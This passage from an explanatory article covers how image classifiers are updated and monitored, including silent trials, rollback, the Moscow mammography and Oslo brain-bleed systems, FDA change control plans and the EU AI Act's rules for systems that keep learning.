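| Old version | 90% | 84% |
| New version | 86% | 85% |

The old version hasn't changed, so its six-point drop in accuracy comes from the change in the pictures. The update raised accuracy by one point on recent pictures but lowered it by four on last year's, which suggests forgetting. An operator who compared only the 90% at launch with today's 85% would blame the update for the whole five-point drop. This test requires a saved copy of the old version and trusted labels for both sets of pictures.

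The software around the model can also cause errors. In the forum thread about birds, a user who identifies many toucans noticed that people in Costa Rica and Panama were choosing a species that lives much further south. Ornithologists had recently split one toucan species into two, and the suggestions had become worse although the network was the same. Another participant explained that after a split, both new species inherit the old one's predictions until the next update.

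### Silent trials, gradual release and rollback

In a silent trial, the new version labels the same incoming pictures as the old one, but users see only the old version's answers. This tests the new version on real pictures without exposing anyone to its mistakes. Scoring it against the labels users accept during the trial would favor the old version, because those users saw the old version's suggestions. As in the example with 1,000 photos, an improved version could look worse. The operator can avoid this bias by getting independent labels for a random sample of the pictures that the two versions label differently.

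To see how people react to the new answers, which a silent trial can't show, the operator can release the new version to a random 5% of users and compare them with the rest. Volunteers would be a poor choice because they may take different photos or correct more mistakes. Gradual release can also reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one photo in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 photos, but would appear about five times if the release covers 50,000.

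A lower rate of corrections among the 5% may mean that the new version makes fewer mistakes, or that it makes subtler ones that users overlook. The operator can find out which by doing a blind audit of photos from both groups. The operator also has to test each form of the model that people use. The version of iNaturalist's model that runs on phones is slightly simplified, so its accuracy may differ from that of the website's model.

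Rollback means returning to the old version if the new one does harm. It works best if the operator has decided in advance what would trigger it, such as a certain rise in missed tumours. The operator needs to save the old version's weights, thresholds and list of classes. If the old version uses stored prototypes, the operator needs to save those too, because embeddings from two different networks are generally not comparable.

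Labels that users accepted from the bad version stay in the database after the operator restores the old one, and training on them can carry the bad version's errors into the next version. If the operator has recorded which version suggested each label, it can leave those labels out of training or have people check them first.

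## How are medical image classifiers updated, and what does the law allow?

Makers and hospitals usually update medical image classifiers by retraining them periodically. US law lets a maker get planned updates authorised in advance, and the EU has a similar rule that does not yet apply. Two systems with published results for several versions, one in Moscow and one in Oslo, improved over time. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from radiologists' feedback.

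### A mammography program in Moscow

Celsus Mammography is a commercial program that marks possible signs of cancer on breast X-rays and gives each breast a score from 0 to 1. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) follows it through five versions in a city-run experiment with AI in radiology. Between March 2021 and December 2022, the program processed about 593,000 examinations from 112 medical facilities. Two of the paper's nine authors work for the program's maker, and most of the others work for the city centre that ran the tests.

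The program analysed each mammogram before a radiologist read it. Radiologists could use on-screen buttons to agree or disagree with the program's results, but this was voluntary. The centre sent the developer 8,406 responses from 33 radiologists, who agreed with the program 79.2% of the time. The developer also received two monthly reports, one on technical faults and one on a random sample of results that an expert had reviewed.

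The answers covered at most 1.4% of the examinations, and each gave little information. "Disagree" could mean that the program had missed a tumour or that it had marked a harmless calcification. Some radiologists may also have agreed out of deference, since the program gave its reading first. Vasilev and colleagues do not report that the developer used the answers as training labels. Radiologists' requests for functions they needed in practice had a clearer effect. In response, the developer added a category for fibrocystic changes, which are benign, and the standard BI-RADS scale for grading findings.

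If the developer changed the network's architecture or what the program did, the new version had to pass an accuracy test on 100 mammograms, half of them abnormal. It needed an AUC of at least 0.81, a threshold based on the lower end of the range for radiologists. No measure could be more than 10% below the figure the developer had claimed. If the developer corrected the code without changing the architecture or functions, the centre continued its monitoring without a new test.

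That exemption is risky, because ordinary code can change a classifier's answers. For example, an error in the step that adjusts an image's brightness would affect every image the network receives. Running 100 stored mammograms through each release would be an easy precaution.

The table shows the test results. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal mammograms that the program flagged, and specificity is the share of normal ones that it cleared.

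| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.73 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.15 | 0.81 | 68% | 84% |
| 0.16 | 0.91 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.17 | 0.94 | 92% | 78% |
| 0.18 | 0.91 | 85% | 93% |

The first version failed the test. The next two flagged more of the abnormal mammograms without raising more false alarms. Version 0.17 caught four more of the 50 abnormal mammograms than version 0.16 but wrongly flagged four more of the 50 normal ones, so its accuracy stayed at 85%.

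In real screening these changes would not cancel out, because most mammograms are normal. Roughly one in ten of the graded examinations in the live phase was abnormal. At that rate, the same changes would mean about 8 more abnormal mammograms caught per 1,000, and 72 more false alarms. (With only 50 mammograms in each group, a shift of four could also be chance.)

Version 0.17 still passed because the developer had claimed a specificity of 82%, and the 10% allowance lowered the threshold to about 74%. The rule didn't compare a new version with the previous one, so an update that made the program worse could pass if the developer had claimed low enough performance.

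The monthly reviews don't settle whether version 0.17 was worse than the previous version. In 2022 an expert radiologist scored 80 randomly chosen results each month. The scores rose overall, from 63.4 to 72.0 out of 100, but dipped in months 15 and 16 of the monitoring. Vasilev and colleagues attribute the dip to a new expert who took over in month 15, but the developer installed version 0.17 in the same month, so the dip could have come from the reviewer, the update or both. If the new expert had also scored some results from the old version, the centre could have separated the two effects.

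With 50 mammograms in each group, every percentage must be an even number, so the figures of 85% and 93% for version 0.18 can't come from that test set. Either the sample changed or the figures contain an error. The centre also used its test set repeatedly and sent the developer reports on the results, so the developer may have kept changes that happened to suit those 100 images.

The program almost certainly improved between versions 0.14 and 0.16, since the gain in sensitivity was large. But between those versions the developer also added training data and changed the image processing and the network, so nobody can tell how much the feedback contributed. In January 2023, Moscow's compulsory health insurance began paying for mammogram readings that used the program.

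The live phase also revealed faults that a fixed test set would miss. Sometimes the program returned no result, or analysed only some of the four images in an examination. The average rate of these faults fell from 9.0% to 1.0%. Some came from the developer's errors, but others came from X-ray machine settings or technicians' mistakes, which retraining would not have fixed.

### A brain-bleed detector in Oslo

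VIOLA-AI is a model for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Oslo University Hospital developed it, along with a platform called NeoMedSys that connects such models to the hospital's image archive. Liu, Nesvold and colleagues tested both from June to August 2024 (*Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model*, 2025). The study covered 2,167 patients with a suspected head injury or stroke, and radiologists' reports confirmed bleeding in 154 of them.

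The retraining loop worked as follows:

1. Hospital staff sent a scan from the archive to the platform.
2. VIOLA-AI outlined any bleeding it found and returned the result to the archive. This took 3 minutes on average, while the radiologist's report took 35.
3. Radiologists marked missed bleeds and false alarms, and corrected the outlines or drew new ones.
4. The developers added corrected scans to the training data, fine-tuned the model and adjusted its threshold.
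5. They compared the candidates on scans kept out of training and installed the best one.

An outline marks exactly where the blood is, so it is far more useful for training than a click on "disagree", but it takes a radiologist much longer to produce. The third version of VIOLA-AI learned from just 40 scans that radiologists had annotated on the platform.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
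|---|---|---|---|
| Training scans with bleeding | 100 | 458 | 498 |
| Sensitivity, live test | 79.2% | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| Specificity, live test | 80.7% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| AUC, live test | 0.873 | 0.913 | 0.949 |
| Sensitivity, held-out test | 84.2% | 98.6% | 100% |

Only the update from version 2 to version 3 used feedback from the platform, although Liu and colleagues credit radiologists' feedback with the improvement from version 1 to version 3. Version 2 improved on version 1 because the developers added 152 scans from a public collection and 206 that they had gathered from local hospitals outside the platform.

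Even the improvement from version 2 to version 3 is uncertain, because version 3 may have been tested on scans it was trained on. In the live test, version 3 found 139 of the 154 bleeds and version 2 found 128. The 154 were all the bleeds confirmed during the study, and radiologists annotated the 40 training scans during the same live evaluation. Liu and colleagues don't say that they removed those 40 scans from the test. If they didn't, version 3 had already trained on about a quarter of the bleeds in the test, and the 11 extra bleeds it found could all be among them.

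The held-out test avoids this problem because its scans weren't used in training. On that test, version 3 found all 70 bleeds and version 2 found 69, so the 40 scans made a difference of one bleed. Version 2 had almost no room to improve, so the test can't show whether the feedback helped with harder cases.

The live and held-out tests used the same 150 scans without bleeding, which the team had picked because earlier models tended to raise false alarms on them. The held-out results probably contain a reporting error. They list specificity as 94% for version 2 and 90% for version 3, which would mean the feedback had made false alarms more common. But the scans were the same as in the live test, and the accuracy and precision listed beside those figures imply a specificity of about 89% for both versions.

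About half of the scans in the live test showed bleeding, compared with 7% of the patients in the study. This makes the program's alarms look more reliable than they would be in daily use. In the test, 89.7% of version 3's alarms were correct. With the same error rates across all 2,167 patients, it would find 139 bleeds and raise about 215 false alarms, so 39% of its alarms would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because the 150 test scans were unusually difficult.

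Some errors may be fixable without retraining. In the examples of missed bleeds that Liu and colleagues show, the model detected something in the right area but gave it a probability of around 0.2 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these bleeds but cause more false alarms.

VIOLA-AI never retrained itself. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) uses it as an example of continuous learning under human supervision. The guide advises against unsupervised retraining in health care, because a model that adapts automatically may start to behave in ways that nobody has tested.

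### Planned changes under US law

In the United States, a maker generally needs new authorisation before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a classifier can be such a change. Since December 2022, the law has also allowed predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

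The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), appeared in August 2025 and recommends that a plan cover three things. In the December 2024 edition, the FDA set them out in detail:

- *The changes themselves.* The maker lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach.
- *The method.* The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It also sets the pass marks in advance.
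- *The risks.* The maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will limit the risks.

Suppose a company sells a brain-bleed detector and wants to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals. Its plan might require each new version to find at least 90% of the bleeds in a test set from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to lose no more than two points of specificity. Once the company has documented the tests, it can sell a version that meets both conditions. If a version fails, the company can keep selling the old one. Releasing the failed version anyway would violate the plan, and the FDA could take legal action, such as seizing the product.

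Such a condition can let small losses add up if it compares each version only with the one before. If specificity may fall by two points with each update, five updates could each pass and together lower it by ten. The company could prevent this by comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised. Guerrieri (2025), an FDA official, notes in the slides *FDA Perspective* that the risk assessment should cover the combined effect of the changes as well as each change separately.

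Changes suitable for a plan include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, supporting another make of scanner, and improving results for a subgroup once more data are available. The device must keep its intended use, so a plan couldn't cover turning a bleed detector into a tumour detector. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A plan to retrain on more mammograms would not have covered version 0.17 of the Moscow program, which also had a new architecture and new categories such as skin thickening. Changing the plan itself generally requires another application.

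The FDA says it will consider plans with automatic updates but regards them as more complex. Makers should state in the plan whether software will make the changes on its own or people will review them first. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that makers set firm limits on what the software may change and discuss the idea with the agency before applying.

Makers can also propose local updates, which give different hospitals or even individual patients their own versions. The plan should then explain which local conditions justify a change. It should also state how often updates will happen, which could be once a year or less often, or continuously as new data arrive. A classifier that keeps adapting to a single hospital can therefore be legal, but its maker would have to convince the FDA that testing can keep up with the updates.

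The FDA recommends that the maker use the device's label to tell users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how well it works. It also recommends that the maker describe the changes as they are carried out, along with the device's current performance.

Another rule limits which version of a device later products can be compared with. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, the maker must use the version from before any changes under the plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has reviewed that version.

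The FDA accepted a plan of this kind before the 2022 law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for modifying the software later.

### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

Under the EU's AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an independent body's approval before sale, as most diagnostic imaging software does. Two of the Act's provisions deal with high-risk systems that keep learning after release.

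Article 15(4) of the Act requires makers to design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain. In a hospital, a loop could start if a radiologist accepted a wrong "no bleeding" result and the scan entered the training data as normal. The Act sets no numerical limit and prescribes no method, so makers have to choose their own safeguards, such as recording the source of each label and auditing a blind sample.

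A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the maker determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This is much like the American plan, but the Act gives far less detail about what the description should contain.

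Article 43(4) applies less clearly to a model that people retrain and release by hand, because the Act's preamble describes continued learning as automatic adaptation. This may make little difference in practice, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes any change the maker planned in the first assessment. Even an unplanned change counts only if it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose.

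None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. Those safety laws continue to apply in the meantime.

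### Should a medical classifier be locked or keep adapting?

A locked classifier keeps the same weights until its maker releases a new version, while an adaptive one keeps changing during use. The main argument for locking is that it gives people time to measure how well a version works. Two sites in Oslo, one of them Norway's largest emergency department, had 154 bleeds in three months. If a classifier's sensitivity is 90%, that is enough to measure it to within about 5 percentage points. Monthly updates would have left about 51 bleeds per version and a margin of error of 8 points. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would have a margin of 15 points even after three months with one version.

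Hospitals that use the same locked version can pool their results, which solves much of this problem. They can't do this if each hospital's copy adapts separately, because they are then testing different models. Locking also makes errors easier to investigate. If a patient is harmed, the hospital can run the scan again on the version that read it.

But a locked model can lose accuracy through data drift, and Guerrieri notes that the decline can be hard to identify. New imaging software changed the results of the fixed breast ultrasound models, for better or worse. A locked model may also be a poor fit for a hospital from the first day. Version 2 of VIOLA-AI found 98.6% of the bleeds in the held-out test but only 83.1% in the live test.

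Locked models may also be poorly tested. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites a study of 521 AI devices authorised by the FDA, more than 40% of which lacked clinical validation data. The paper also says that makers could update locked models periodically, but that there are few examples of this in practice. It proposes that models keep learning in use while the hospital monitors them continuously, so that each deployment becomes a kind of local clinical trial.

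Some early-stage drug trials, cited as a precedent for classifiers that adapt in use, have an algorithm choose each patient's treatment based on earlier patients' results. The comparison is limited because the drugs in those trials stay the same, so evidence about each one accumulates. When a classifier adapts, the product being tested changes, and last month's results may be poor evidence of how today's version performs.

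Rosenthal and colleagues would judge the whole system by final results such as patients' outcomes, without necessarily identifying which part caused a change. This could catch a decline that a narrow accuracy test would miss, but a hospital that doesn't know the cause can't tell whether to restore an earlier model or repair a scanner. Outcomes can also mislead, as in the intensive-care simulation, where the records made the model look better because its false alarms had come true.

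Their proposal is mainly about large language models, and they concede that image-based diagnosis is less likely to benefit, because the task is so predictable. They also accept that the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits when no human checks the results.

For now, locked versions with regular, tested updates seem a better choice for image classifiers than continuous learning. They let a maker respond to new scanners and patients, and each version stays in use long enough for hospitals to measure its errors. The makers of both the Moscow and the Oslo systems updated them this way. Neither study compared the two approaches, so a classifier that learns continuously might still do better in a large hospital with plenty of reliable labels.

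Adaptive systems also need permanent staff. Longo and colleagues warn that when project teams break up at the end of a study, nobody is responsible for the models they leave behind. Without anyone in charge, a locked model slowly goes out of date, but an adaptive one could keep learning from bad labels. A hospital that lets its classifier adapt would have to run its own blind audits and keep a saved version to return to.

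A fair comparison would be relatively easy to set up. Liu and colleagues suggest a trial randomized by week. A hospital could use the locked version in some weeks and the retrained one in others, run the unused version silently alongside, and get blind labels for the scans on which the two disagreed.
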